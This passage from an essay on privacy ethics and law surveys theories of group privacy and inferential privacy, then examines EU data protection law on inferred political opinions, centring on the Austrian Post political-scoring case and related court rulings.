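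Taylor and colleagues describe this as a difference between "their" privacy and "its" privacy. One of the book's editors, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, illustrates the difference with a pile of library books. Sceptics think only the members of a group can have rights, just as each book has an author but the pile does not. Moderate defenders think a group has rights because its members do, just as the pile can burn because each book can. Strong defenders think a group can have some rights that none of its members has, just as the pile may be too heavy for one person to lift although every book in it is light.

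### Privacy among people who know one another

Edward Bloustein, an American legal scholar who wrote about group privacy in the 1970s, was concerned with people who choose to associate. They need to share feelings, exchange information and make plans together, and will do so only if they can rely on one another to keep what they hear within the group. He therefore argued that the law should protect confidences within an association as well as individuals' secrets. He compared such confidences to the huddle in American football, where a team agrees its next move out of the other side's hearing. In his view, individual privacy protects personal liberty and integrity, while group privacy protects the integrity of the social structure. He held that the right to group privacy belongs to the people in the association, not to the association as a separate entity.

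This explains what is wrong with an employer listening in on a union meeting. It is less useful for judging a firm that estimates the union members' opinions from their card purchases, because the firm has not broken a confidence.

The ethicists Michele Loi and Markus Christen treat these as two concepts of group privacy. They name one after the saying "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas". A group has this kind of privacy when all its members know certain facts about one another and outsiders do not. The outsiders can be everyone else or only some people, so friends can keep a wild weekend private from their families even if the local police know everything. This is more than the sum of the friends' individual privacy, because the others don't know a secret that is private to one of them. Loi and Christen find it plausible that groups have a right to this kind of privacy.

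Their other concept, inferential privacy, concerns the conclusions outsiders draw about everyone who shares a feature, such as smoking. They argue that neither individuals nor groups can have an absolute right to it, since that would forbid far too much. They accept that there may be a limited right, but if people have no shared plans or awareness of being a group, each person holds it separately. They leave open whether self-aware groups can have such a right as groups. An algorithmic group can become self-aware. For example, if a streaming service put the people it classes as fans of 1980s cult horror in touch with one another, they might start to act together.

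Many examples that make group privacy seem obvious, such as families and friendships, involve information shared in confidence. They don't show that anyone has a right not to have things inferred about them.

### Harm through a group's characteristics

In 1999 the philosopher Anton Vedder proposed the term "categorical privacy" for people's interest in information attributed to them as members of a group. Asgarinia (2023) explains the distinction behind the idea in *Big Data as Tracking Technology and Problems of the Group*. A group profile is "distributive" if every member has the property it describes, as when a clinic lists patients who have all tested positive for a disease. It is "non-distributive" if it describes the group only through averages or probabilities, as a group estimate does.

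Vedder argues that when analysts turn personal data into a general statement about a group, data protection no longer covers the statement because it identifies nobody. Other people can then apply the statement to members, whether or not it is true of them. A member who loses a job or a loan as a result is no better off than if somebody had revealed a secret. He concludes that privacy should also cover information that people attribute to someone because of their group.

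Suppose an employer rejects applicants from a minority because 62% of its members hold an unpopular view. The employer has acted on an opinion that some applicants had kept private and blamed others for an opinion they don't hold. Categorical privacy explains both wrongs without assuming that the minority itself has rights. But doctors also apply non-distributive profiles when they offer a test to everyone over 50, which most patients welcome. The theory therefore needs a rule for which characteristics and uses it covers. Asgarinia suggests part of this rule by focusing on sensitive information that affects who gets things like jobs, loans and insurance.

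### Floridi's case for the group itself

In the book that Taylor and colleagues edited, Floridi argues in four main steps that some privacy belongs to the group as a group.

Floridi begins with what a group is. He argues that only groups somebody has picked out for a purpose matter, so nobody needs to go through every possible group asking which have rights. That would be impossible even for the district's 10,000 adults, who could form so many different groups that the number has 3,011 digits. The profiling that creates a group also gives its members a reason to object.

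He also argues that groups can have rights that their members don't have separately, such as a nation's right to govern itself. Another example is the right to a private funeral, since it would be odd to say that each mourner has that right individually.

He then argues that privacy protects identity, because information makes up the identity of a person or group. On this view, taking or changing information without consent is more like kidnapping than trespassing. Kidnapping is wrong in public places too, and he uses this to explain privacy in public. He rejects the view that personal information is property, partly because people still have their information after someone else acquires it. He also thinks that objecting to the bad consequences of losing privacy is not enough, because a society with no privacy might be better off overall.

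Finally, he observes that organisations using large datasets are usually interested in a type of person rather than a particular individual. He compares most people to sardines in a shoal, where the net is meant to catch the whole shoal, and concludes that protecting any one person requires protecting the group.

The funeral example supports a right for people who know one another, but it doesn't show that "rollercoaster romantics" have one. The sardine argument fits algorithmic groups better, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because we protect the shoal to save each sardine. Floridi accepts this and calls the weaker conclusion the least that the law should recognise. The stronger conclusion depends on his claim that information makes up a group's identity. If that is right, a historian's unwelcome findings about a town also interfere with its identity. Floridi allows exceptions, but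 his presumption in favour of privacy would require the historian to justify the work, whereas most people would expect the town to justify stopping it.

### Populations that nobody needs to identify

Linnet Taylor, another of the book's editors, starts from practical risks, mainly in poorer countries. Phones and satellites let distant organisations follow whole populations without knowing anyone's name. Taylor reports that only 8 of 55 sub-Saharan African countries had data protection laws in 2013. Such laws mostly cover identifiable people, yet people who commit ethnic violence and governments that turn migrants away often choose their targets by group. She concludes that groups need protection as groups.

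In one scenario, mobile phone data show how many migrants are crossing the Mediterranean, where they set out from and which route they took. A government could use these data to decide which boats to rescue without identifying any passengers. In a real case from 2011, a Harvard project examined satellite images of Sudan for evidence of massacres. Even the most precise images available to civilian researchers were not detailed enough to identify a person. The project's director, Nathaniel Raymond, saw circumstantial evidence that people on the ground were making decisions based on its reports. He did not know whether the reports had led attackers to move faster.

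Taylor also describes a case from Kenya, where people discovered that somebody had used their details from M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, to support the registration of new political parties. The details belonged to identifiable people, so ordinary data protection would apply, but whoever took them wanted large numbers of supporters, not these particular people.

Taylor acknowledges that most of her main cases involve potential harm, and the same methods can save lives. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used phone records to follow people leaving the capital so that cholera prevention could reach them. Taylor therefore doesn't call for a ban. She argues that researchers who affect a population from a distance should be accountable to it, and that being unable to ask for its consent should count as a serious problem. This is a strong argument that the organisations holding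 the data have duties, but it does not settle whether the population has a right as a single entity.

### A right for algorithmic groups

Brent Mittelstadt, a scholar of data ethics, makes the most detailed case that algorithmic groups can have a right to privacy:

1. A profiling system gives each person a second identity, consisting of all the groups it has put them in. A name or identity number picks out one person, but this identity connects a person with others.
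2. Shared behaviour defines these groups. Mittelstadt calls the defining features "behavioural identity tokens". In the driving-charge example, one might be "buys a monthly bus pass but no petrol".
3. Members share these tokens, and what some members do affects all of them. If the bus-pass holders among the firm's volunteers turned against the charge, the model would lower its estimate for every bus-pass holder, including people who had given it no data.
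4. As Floridi argues, information about a group makes up its identity. Adding to it without consent breaches the group's "inviolate personality", a phrase from an 1890 article on privacy by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. The breach does not depend on whether the information is accurate or does any harm.
5. Something can have interests that others must respect even if it can't act or know that it exists. Philosophers call this being a moral patient.
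6. Algorithmic groups can therefore have a right to privacy that is separate from their members' rights.

Mittelstadt considers three versions of a group right to privacy. The strongest would give groups control over profiling, and the weakest would only encourage companies to explain it. He thinks the middle version, a right to oversee profiling, is feasible.

Since algorithmic groups can't sue, he looks to American law for models. In a class action, one plaintiff sues on behalf of many people who may never have met, such as all the owners of a faulty car. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because it harms a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, more than others, even if nobody intended it. Both deal with harm after it has happened. A legislature could also act in advance by forbidding certain kinds of profile, question or data.

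He concedes that people who don't know they are in a group can't seek a remedy, and that one determined member could end up speaking for everyone. He also accepts that bans could block useful research, and that violations would be harder to detect than in a disparate impact case, where the court at least knows which group to look at. He is tentative about whether a group can hold rights. If it can't, he says, the same protections could rest on individuals' rights or on duties for the companies that process data. In practice, he would weigh the group's right against individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis.

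The fifth step is the hardest to defend. Mittelstadt suggests that companies could infer a group's wishes from its members' known interests, such as an interest in accurate classification. But members with unpopular opinions may prefer a model that misclassifies them. Guessing the group's wishes is also another inference about the group that nobody has agreed to. The comparison with class actions does not show that the group has a right of its own either, because each car owner has a claim and the class action lets the courts hear those claims together.

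### Predictive privacy

The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff treats prediction as a threat to privacy distinct from two older ones. According to *Predictive Privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2022), somebody violates the predictive privacy of a person or group by predicting sensitive information about them, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment.

| Attack | What the attacker does | When it became prominent | Who is exposed |
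|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Takes data from a place that should be secure | 1960s | People whose records the attacker obtains |
| Re-identification | Connects an anonymous record with its owner | 1990s | People in the released data |
| Prediction | Uses many people's data to estimate facts about others | 2010s | Anyone whose ordinary behavioural data the attacker has |

In his example of re-identification, Massachusetts gave researchers hospital records in the late 1990s covering about 135,000 state employees and their dependents, with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a student at MIT, identified the record of the governor, William Weld, by linking the data with other information. Better anonymisation could have prevented this, but it does little to prevent prediction.

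A prediction's accuracy does not affect whether a violation has occurred. An insurer that charges someone more because of a wrong prediction has treated them unequally, and correcting the model would only change who pays more. Mühlhoff argues that meeting an accuracy standard does not make the unequal treatment legitimate. This position goes further than a right to reasonable inferences, which would allow well-founded predictions. It suits political opinions well, because a list of dissidents can be more dangerous when it is accurate. Accuracy still matters when deciding on a remedy.

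Bank advisers and recruiters have long predicted what people are like from experience and prejudice. Mühlhoff thinks the difference now is that a company can apply one model to millions of people at almost no extra cost. Each person's loss, such as a slightly higher price, may be too small to justify a lawsuit, but the loss to society can be large. He therefore treats predictive privacy as a collective good that supports equality and fairness, in addition to the claims people have as individuals. Since one person's data help predict facts about others, he also thinks people owe it to others to be careful with their own data.

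This avoids having to decide who leads an algorithmic group, because the good belongs to the whole community. But the definition is very broad. A canvasser who skips a house because a garden sign suggests the household will vote for the other side has also treated people differently because of a prediction about something sensitive. Mühlhoff can answer that his concern is with automated systems that sort whole populations. In that case, scale is part of the wrong, and his short definition omits it.

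The American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen also looks beyond the individual and treats data as a set of relations between people. A volunteer who shares her purchases has a "vertical" relation with the firm that collects them and a "horizontal" relation with everyone whose views the firm can estimate from hers. Much of the value of data, and much of the harm, comes from the horizontal relations, so giving each person more control over their own records misses the main problem. Viljoen wants democratic institutions that represent everyone with a stake to decide which uses are justified. Such an institution could let a council use an estimate to plan bus routes but stop a party from using the same estimate to choose which streets to ignore. Her approach depends heavily on the institution, however. A majority could vote to monitor an unpopular minority, so the minority would still need rights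 that a vote can't remove.

### Estimates that never become labels

Suppose a firm infers from purchases and posts that 62% of a religious minority hold an unpopular view, and publishes the figure without labeling any individual. The theories differ on whether the firm has wronged anyone.

| Theory | Who has the claim | Is the estimate itself a wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Bloustein | People who confide in one another | No, unless the firm broke a confidence |
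| Loi and Christen | Individuals, or possibly a self-aware group | Not in general, because any right is limited |
| Vedder | Each member | Not until somebody applies it to a member |
| Floridi | The group | Yes, unless special circumstances justify it |
| Taylor | The population | It depends on who could act on it and whether they answer to the minority |
| Mittelstadt | The group | Yes, though the benefits may outweigh it |
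| Mühlhoff | The members and society | Yes, if it could lead to unequal treatment |
| Viljoen | Everyone the data connect | It depends on the purpose and on who decided |

Floridi's and Mittelstadt's premises imply a breach in the case of the driving-charge district and the 49%, just as they do for the minority and the 62%, because the firm has again added to a group's identity without asking. This is hard to accept, since a council needs to know roughly what its residents want. Both would let some other considerations override the right, but then the distinction between the harmless estimate and the dangerous one depends almost entirely on those considerations.

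Vedder's theory has the opposite weakness, because the minority has nothing to object to until somebody uses the figure against a member, and by then the damage may be hard to trace. The most convincing position lies between the two. A firm that publishes a figure has a duty to consider how others are likely to use it, and that duty is stronger when the figure describes an exposed minority than when it describes a district arguing about traffic. Taylor's, Mühlhoff's and Viljoen's theories all support a duty like this, and none of them depends on the group being a separate being with rights.

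### Do group claims reduce to members' claims?

Asgarinia gives two reasons to reject the sceptical view that when an inference harms a group, only the individual people it harms have a claim. First, a model may learn from patients who all gave informed consent, so nobody violates their rights, but still expose everyone else with the disease. Second, members of a group have different interests, so the group's interest can't simply be the sum of theirs.

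Neither reason is decisive. Each of the other patients could also have a claim. If members' interests conflict, there may be no single group interest to protect. *A Theory of Group Privacy* (Puri, 2020) bases a group right more modestly on each individual's interest in the social identity that comes from taking part in groups. The right's value then comes from what it does for members, and this basis still explains why one member can't secure it alone.

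The case for a right separate from those of individual members is stronger for a church or a nation, because its decisions and history outlast its current members. The claims of algorithmic groups probably reduce to those of their members. That does not make individual lawsuits adequate, since each person's loss may be small or they may not notice it.

### Can an algorithmic group hold or waive a right?

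People can usually waive their rights, for example by agreeing to a search or signing a consent form. Because an algorithmic group can't agree to anything, its right to privacy would work as a ban unless somebody else could waive it on the group's behalf. The group may also disappear when the firm retrains its model, leaving a court with no group to compensate.

One reply is that holding a right does not require the ability to choose. Some philosophers think rights protect choices, but others think they protect interests, and on this second view a newborn baby has rights. Asgarinia adopts the interest view, but still finds that algorithmic groups fail the usual tests. They lack the unity of a corporation, whose identity survives when its staff change. Their members also can't produce a shared good through joint action, as the members of a cultural community can, because they don't know that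 their actions depend on one another's.

She argues that people may still have good practical reasons to grant these groups a right, such as protecting members whose relationships would suffer if health information about the group came out. That is a reason to restrict the release of the information, but it doesn't show that the group must hold a right, because a duty on hospitals would have the same effect. The comparison with a baby is also weaker than it looks, because a baby will feel the loss if an adult neglects its interests, while only the members can feel a loss to the group.

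### Does discrimination law already cover the wrong?

Some of the harm to groups is ordinary discrimination. Asgarinia cites a finding that Black or Latinx people made up 92% of those arrested in New York City for breaking Covid-19 rules. A court could examine that pattern without a theory of group privacy. Asgarinia also assumes that a group's right to privacy only protects it from discrimination, which makes it hard to say what a separate right would add.

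Mittelstadt argues that discrimination law protects familiar categories, such as race and sex, but a model can disadvantage people because of a combination of habits that fits none of them. US federal employment law, for example, does not list political opinion as a protected characteristic. Legislators could extend the list, but they could not include every combination of habits a model might find.

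Even a much longer list would leave some harms uncovered. A security service may monitor a minority's language without refusing anybody a job or a flat. People who stop posting because they fear being profiled are harmed before anyone treats them differently. Mühlhoff's theory deals best with these cases because he wants protection to begin before unequal treatment happens. For hiring, housing and credit, stronger discrimination law may be the simpler answer.

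### Can leaders use the right against dissenters?

A group right to privacy raises the same problem as group consent, because a union's leaders could use it to block an estimate showing that many members disagree with them. Such a right could also hide how a group treats its members. In another chapter of *Group Privacy*, Kieron O'Hara and Dave Robertson quote Adam Smith's account of a poor man who moves to the city and joins a small religious sect, whose members watch his conduct closely and expel him if he causes a scandal. Smith thought this improved people's morals, but a member with doubts might reasonably want outsiders to know what happens inside the sect. Floridi acknowledges that privacy can also hide abuse in families.

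He also describes intimate groups as extremely fragile when a member betrays a confidence. That is a fair description of friendship, but the leaders of a sect could also accuse a whistleblower of betraying a confidence.

Defenders of group privacy can reduce the harm by protecting a group from outsiders without giving it power over its members. A union could object to an employer secretly profiling its members, but it could not stop a member from answering a pollster. Mittelstadt also suggests giving every member an equal right, so that each can check anyone who tries to control how the group appears. Both safeguards work by giving rights to individuals. A union could still have its own right to confidential meetings, but it could not veto what researchers learn from members who choose to talk.

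## When does data protection law cover an inferred opinion?

EU data protection law covers an inferred opinion as soon as somebody attaches it to an identifiable person, even if the opinion is only a statistical guess. The law hardly applies while the guess describes only a group. The Austrian courts drew this line in a dispute of more than seven years over Austrian Post, the country's main postal company, which had scored about 2.2 million people on their interest in different parties' election advertising. US law gives patchier protection, and the constitutional guarantee of free speech limits what legislators there can forbid.

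### How Austrian Post scored people it had never asked

Besides delivering letters, Austrian Post sells addresses to advertisers. *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, describes how the company began estimating interest in election advertising in 2017. Polling firms ran anonymous surveys for it, asking people their age, education, income and place of residence, and whether they were interested in the parties' election advertising. The company sorted the population into marketing groups by demographic traits and place of residence. It then combined the survey answers with regional election results to calculate how likely members of each group were to be interested in each party's advertising.

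It had only group estimates until it placed named people in the groups and gave each person their group's figures. A record could contain someone's title, name, address and date of birth, and a rating of "very low", "low", "high" or "very high" for each of five parties.

The driving-charge firm would be doing the same if it marked every older non-graduate as 35% likely to support the charge. The scores could help a party even if they were a poor description of the people it wrote to. Suppose 10% of all Austrians would welcome a party's advertising, and 30% of one marketing group would. If the party wrote only to that group, each letter would be three times as likely to reach an interested person as a letter sent to a random Austrian, but 70% of the recipients would not be interested.

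After press reports about the trade, the Austrian data protection authority opened an inquiry in January 2019. Five weeks later it banned the processing and ordered the company to erase the data. The EDPB's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG* (2019) adds that the authority found fault with the company's risk assessment and its records of the processing.

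### The defence that these were only averages

Austrian Post argued that it had no information about anyone's politics. It said its figures described anonymous marketing groups and were at most a guess about any individual in a group. It also argued that if a group's average became personal data whenever somebody could place a person in the group, publishing election results would be illegal, because anyone can use them to guess how a neighbour voted.

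The argument was reasonable, and the Austrian lawyer Rainer Knyrim had made a similar one in a 2019 article. It correctly described where the numbers came from, but the courts rejected it because of what the company did with them afterwards.

The Federal Administrative Court, which heard the case first, used three tests that European regulators had set out in 2007. *Austria*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the ruling, explains how the court applied them.

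| Test | What it asks | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the information concern a particular person? | Yes, each record linked a name to a probability |
| Purpose | Does somebody use it to evaluate people or treat them in a certain way? | Yes, to avoid sending adverts to uninterested people |
| Impact | Could its use affect the person's rights or interests? | Yes, some people would get a party's adverts and others would not |

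The EU's Court of Justice, the highest authority on EU law, requires only one of these tests to be met, so the company would have lost on any of them. The court established this in a 2017 case, when it decided that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper are the candidate's personal data, even though they are only the examiner's opinion.

In December 2021 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the lower court. It held that a statement about a person is personal data even if it is wrong or only a probability. An election analysis differs because it does not assign a presumed vote to any individual. The judges conceded that an outsider who knows enough about someone could use such an analysis to guess that person's vote. But the outsider would then be making the connection, whereas Austrian Post had made it in its own files for each named person. The court found the point so clear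 that it did not refer the question to the Court of Justice.

Austria's Supreme Court, which hears civil cases, had reached the same result that April in a lawsuit by a man whom the company had scored. It distinguished collective statements about a group from marking an individual as a member of the group. A report that people on a certain street tend to be wealthy is a collective statement, whereas a customer file that puts each resident in a high-spending class marks individuals.

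### Why a guess can reveal a political opinion

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership unless an exception applies. The most familiar exception is explicit consent, which Austrian Post had not sought. The company argued that only a person's own actions can reveal their opinion, and that it had derived its scores from other people's answers.

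The Supreme Court based its answer on one of the main purposes of Article 9, which is to protect people from discrimination. A suspected opinion can lead to discrimination as easily as a real one. The man who sued was in the target group for the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). An employer who dislikes the FPÖ might reject him because of that record, even if he has never voted for the party.

Austrian Post also argued that only some combinations of scores suggest a preference. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof replied that rejecting a party, or being indifferent to all of them, is a political attitude too, so it did not need to examine each person's ratings. The court was not persuaded by the claim that the only consequence was whether someone received an advert, because the company had sold the data to parties standing for election.

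Member states may permit the processing of special category data for reasons of substantial public interest. Austrian trade law allows address dealers to use marketing classifications, which might have brought the company within this exception. But the Federal Administrative Court held that a marketing company's commercial interest is not a public interest of this kind, and the company did not pursue the point on appeal.

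Since then, the Court of Justice has ruled three times that data can reveal something sensitive indirectly:

- In August 2022 (case C-184/20) it considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required people running publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, which the state then published online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so a reader could deduce a person's sexual orientation. The court held that this was enough for Article 9.
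- In July 2023 (C-252/21) it considered Facebook's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. If such data reveal something sensitive, Article 9 applies even if the information is wrong and even if the company was not trying to obtain it.
- In October 2024 (C-21/23) it considered a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The orders were health data although the medicines needed no prescription, and although a customer might have bought them for somebody else.

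In all three cases the sensitive information came from facts about the person or from something they had done. The Austrian judgments go further, because only a person's resemblance to others linked them to the inferred opinion.

The rulings don't settle how strong a clue must be. A regular payment to a political party almost certainly reveals a political opinion. A monthly bus pass is a weak clue to someone's view of a driving charge, and the Supreme Court accepted that data do not fall under Article 9 merely because somebody could draw vague conclusions from them. Once the driving-charge firm uses the bus pass to record a 67% chance of support beside a person's name, that record is much easier to classify as data revealing a political opinion.

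### The fine and the claim for damages

The authority fined Austrian Post in October 2019, and the courts took until 2026 to settle the amount (GRC Report, *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*).

| Date | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Data protection authority | €18 million |
| 2020 | Federal Administrative Court ends the proceedings | None |
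| December 2024 | Federal Administrative Court, deciding the case again | €16 million |
| June 2026 | Verwaltungsgerichtshof | €13 million |

The company escaped in 2020 on a procedural point. The authority had not identified a person within the company whose wrongdoing it could attribute to the company, as Austrian courts then required. In December 2023, the Court of Justice decided in a case about a German property company that EU law imposes no such requirement. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof then sent the Austrian case back for a new decision.

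According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), the judges made the final reduction because Austrian Post's data protection staff had at least reviewed the scores with the departments concerned. The staff wrongly concluded that the scores were not personal data, so they never asked whether Article 9 applied. The judges still called this gross negligence. They added that a deterrent was necessary even though the company had already banned the practice, because it continues to trade in addresses.

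The €13 million fine comes to about €5.90 for each of the 2.2 million people given a political label, and part of it is for a different violation, using data on how often people received parcels. The amount per person is small, but the total is large by Austrian standards. When the fine was €16 million, Enforcement Tracker's *Austrian Post* listed it as the highest of the 38 Austrian fines in its database.

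Compensation could cost a company far more. The man in the FPÖ target group asked for €1,000, saying that the label had caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. His record had not gone to any third party. *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on case C-300/21, explains that a person must show an infringement, damage, and a causal link between the two. The damage does not have to reach any particular level of seriousness, and national courts decide how much it is worth.

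Paying €1,000 to each of the 2.2 million people would have cost €2.2 billion, nearly 170 times the fine. That is unlikely to happen, because each person would have to learn of the label, sue and prove that it had harmed them, which someone who was not bothered by it could not do.

### Where the protection stops

The GDPR's opening notes, which courts use to interpret its articles, make clear that group estimates are outside it. Recital 26 excludes anonymous information, including information used for statistics. Recital 162 explains that when somebody processes personal data for statistical purposes, the result is aggregate data, and nobody uses it to support decisions about a particular person. For the driving-charge project, the position is roughly this:

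| Step | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|
| The firm records volunteers' names, answers and purchases | Yes |
| It buys the purchase records of other residents it can identify | Yes |
| It gives a named resident a 67% chance of supporting the charge | Yes, probably under Article 9 |
| It publishes the figure of 49% for the district | No |
| A party reads the figure and stops campaigning there | No |
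| An employer's software marks an applicant from the district as 49% likely to support the charge | Yes |

The law therefore covers more of the project than the published figure would suggest. Cerina and Duch's election method, which labels each account first, would create special category data in Europe even if the researchers deleted the labels the next day. They would need an exception, such as the one for data that a person has "manifestly made public". That exception might apply to a user who posts about voting for a candidate, but it would be hard to apply to a user who has only posted about football.

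Under the GDPR, reusing data for statistics is compatible with the original purpose of collection if there are safeguards, and national laws may allow statistical work on special category data. Pollsters and statistical offices have good reason to defend the boundary between personal data and statistics about groups, because without it a newspaper might need a legal basis to report how pensioners voted.

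Residents whose data the firm never used have nothing to see, correct or erase under the GDPR. The GDPR also does not protect a religious minority against a published estimate that 62% of its members hold an unpopular view. If an employer's software copies the 62% into an applicant's file, the applicant gains rights over that entry. If a manager reads the figure in a newspaper and rejects her because of it without recording the reason, the GDPR probably does not apply, since it covers automated processing and structured files but not a person's thoughts. She would have to rely on discrimination law.

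Very small groups are an exception. The Supreme Court noted that a statistic is anonymous only if it allows no conclusions about an individual, which depends on the size of the group and the detail of the figures. A figure for a street with ten voters might therefore fall under the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells political scores to employers or landlords. Article 22 probably offers little protection against advertising, because receiving the wrong leaflet rarely has such a significant effect.

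### The proposal to redefine personal data

Steven Millendorf, an American privacy lawyer, notes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to add three sentences to the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would be personal for an organisation only if that organisation had means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

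This could have helped the driving-charge firm, which has card numbers but no names, though not Austrian Post, which held the names. The driving-charge firm could have put a political label on every card and argued that the GDPR did not apply to it, even if it sold the labels to someone who could match the cards to people. It can already make part of this argument, because the Court of Justice accepted in September 2025 that coded data may be personal for one organisation and not for another.

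The EU's data protection board and its data protection supervisor drew a "firm red line" against the new definition, in the words of GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. A leaked draft of the national governments' position, dated 20 February 2026, dropped the change, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The 21 May version also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and the governments kept the existing definition in the position they agreed in October. The European Parliament also has a say in the final text, and the existing definition applies for now.

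### German parties and other people's labels

Unlike Austrian Post, which made its own labels, most political advertisers use a platform's labels and never see the list of people who receive their adverts. In 2021 the television programme *ZDF Magazin Royale* revealed that every party in the German parliament was using microtargeting on Facebook. It asked viewers to install a browser extension that recorded the adverts they saw and how the parties had targeted them. The privacy group noyb used the data to identify violations against particular people, and filed complaints in 2023.

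On 21 October 2026 noyb announced that the Berlin data protection authority had reprimanded the Christian Democrats (CDU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the Left. The authority found that they had used people's political interests to target adverts during the 2021 federal election without consent or any other legal basis. A party can therefore break the law by choosing an audience, even if the platform inferred the interests. The complaint against the far-right AfD is still open because the party went to court to avoid answering the authority's questions. A Berlin court has so far ruled against the party and told it to answer.

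The European Commission made the same mistake, according to the EU's data protection supervisor, when it used special category data to choose the audience for advertisements promoting its proposal to scan private messages, known to critics as "chat control". The Commission argued that the EU treaty authorises it to inform the public. According to heise online's *Advertising for chat control*, the supervisor decided that this general power did not justify microtargeting, and that the Commission had no valid legal basis.

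The Berlin authority did not ban the practice or fine anybody, and it took more than three years, during which Germany held another federal election. Max Schrems, noyb's honorary chairman, thinks the cases may matter more for future compliance. That seems a fair hope, though it depends on the authority acting quickly if a party repeats the practice. The EU has since adopted separate rules on political advertising and on AI.

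### Should the law ask whether an inference is reasonable?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits most inferences about people's politics, whether or not they are reliable. For less sensitive inferences, such as that someone is impulsive or likely to move house, the GDPR does little to control the conclusion itself. In a 2019 article, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" to address this.

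"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (2019) argued that EU law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data. People have fairly strong rights over the data they hand over, but weaker rights to see, correct or erase what a company concludes from it. The argument rested partly on a 2014 Court of Justice ruling about people applying for residence in the Netherlands. The court held that applicants could see the data in their files, but that the officials' legal analysis of the data was not itself personal data. Austrian Post relied on the same ruling, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, answered that a legal analysis is quite different from a score attached to a person's name.

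Wachter and Mittelstadt's right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but still feed into important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain three things:

1. Why these data are an acceptable basis for this inference.
2. Why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision.
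3. Whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Afterwards, people could challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. Under this system, Austrian Post would have had to justify using a person's age, income and neighbourhood to predict party preference, and to say how often its "high" ratings were right. A company could show that its predictions were accurate and still fail to justify the data it used. For example, a person's religion may predict their vote quite well, but many people would object to a company using it.

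The proposal handles ordinary predictions better than political ones. Accuracy doesn't make a list of dissidents any safer, so everything would depend on what is judged acceptable, and it is unclear who should decide that or by what standard. Legislators might prefer a prohibition with exceptions because it is more predictable. Part of the article is also out of date. In 2019 it was uncertain whether Article 9 applied to a company that did not intend to learn anything sensitive or whose data were unreliable, but the 2023 Facebook ruling settled that neither matters. The right would belong to individuals, so nobody could use it to challenge the 62% figure for the minority.

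### If AI can infer anything, is all data sensitive?

The rulings on indirect revelation create a difficulty because shopping, music and location data can all contain hints about politics, and better models find more of them. If every hint counts, nearly all personal data become special category data, and a supermarket needs explicit consent to keep a till receipt. Legislators could respond by abandoning the category, but a record of party membership would then get no more protection than other personal data.

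*Countering Privacy Nihilism* rejects the assumption behind this dilemma, which it calls "everything from everything": that AI can infer any fact from any other. It uses "privacy nihilism" to mean giving up on categories of data because of this assumption. The chapter argues that people who accept the assumption take developers' claims at face value, and it calls reading political orientation into whatever data are at hand "conceptual overfitting".

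AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, drew on a century of research into protein structure. Many models that infer personality or politics have no comparable theory behind them. Developers usually train such a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another, which can't reveal a bad definition. If a developer defines conservatives as people who comment in a conservative forum, the test set uses the same definition. A high score then shows that the model can predict who comments there, but it may do much worse at predicting who votes conservative.

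This is a good reason for a court to be sceptical of a vague hint, and it fits the Austrian Supreme Court's refusal to treat every vague conclusion as sensitive. It is weaker as a general defence of data categories, because a label can harm someone even if the concept behind it is confused. Language models also already tell Democrats from Republicans fairly well among people who write a lot online, and they will probably improve.

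The chapter's other argument applies however good the models are. It proposes keeping data types as one consideration among several, as in Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. On this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting it came from, including who passes it to whom and why. A person gives the post office an address so that letters arrive. If the post office uses it to sell a political score to a party, the flow is inappropriate whether the score is right or wrong. A statistical office could use the same address to draw a survey sample without much objection.

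Contextual integrity is harder to apply than a fixed list. It works best where people already share expectations, as patients and doctors do, but people may reasonably disagree about what is appropriate in a political campaign. With a list, a regulator can at least tell a company in advance what it may not do.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on the state and the industry. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as in its order against the data broker Mobilewalla, but only one company at a time.

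California deals with inferences more explicitly than any other US state. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, personal information includes any inference that a business draws from a consumer's data to create a profile of traits such as her preferences, attitudes, behaviour or psychological trends. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that a business must disclose such inferences to a consumer who asks for her data, even if it generated them internally. The business may withhold a trade secret, but it can't refuse just by claiming to have one.

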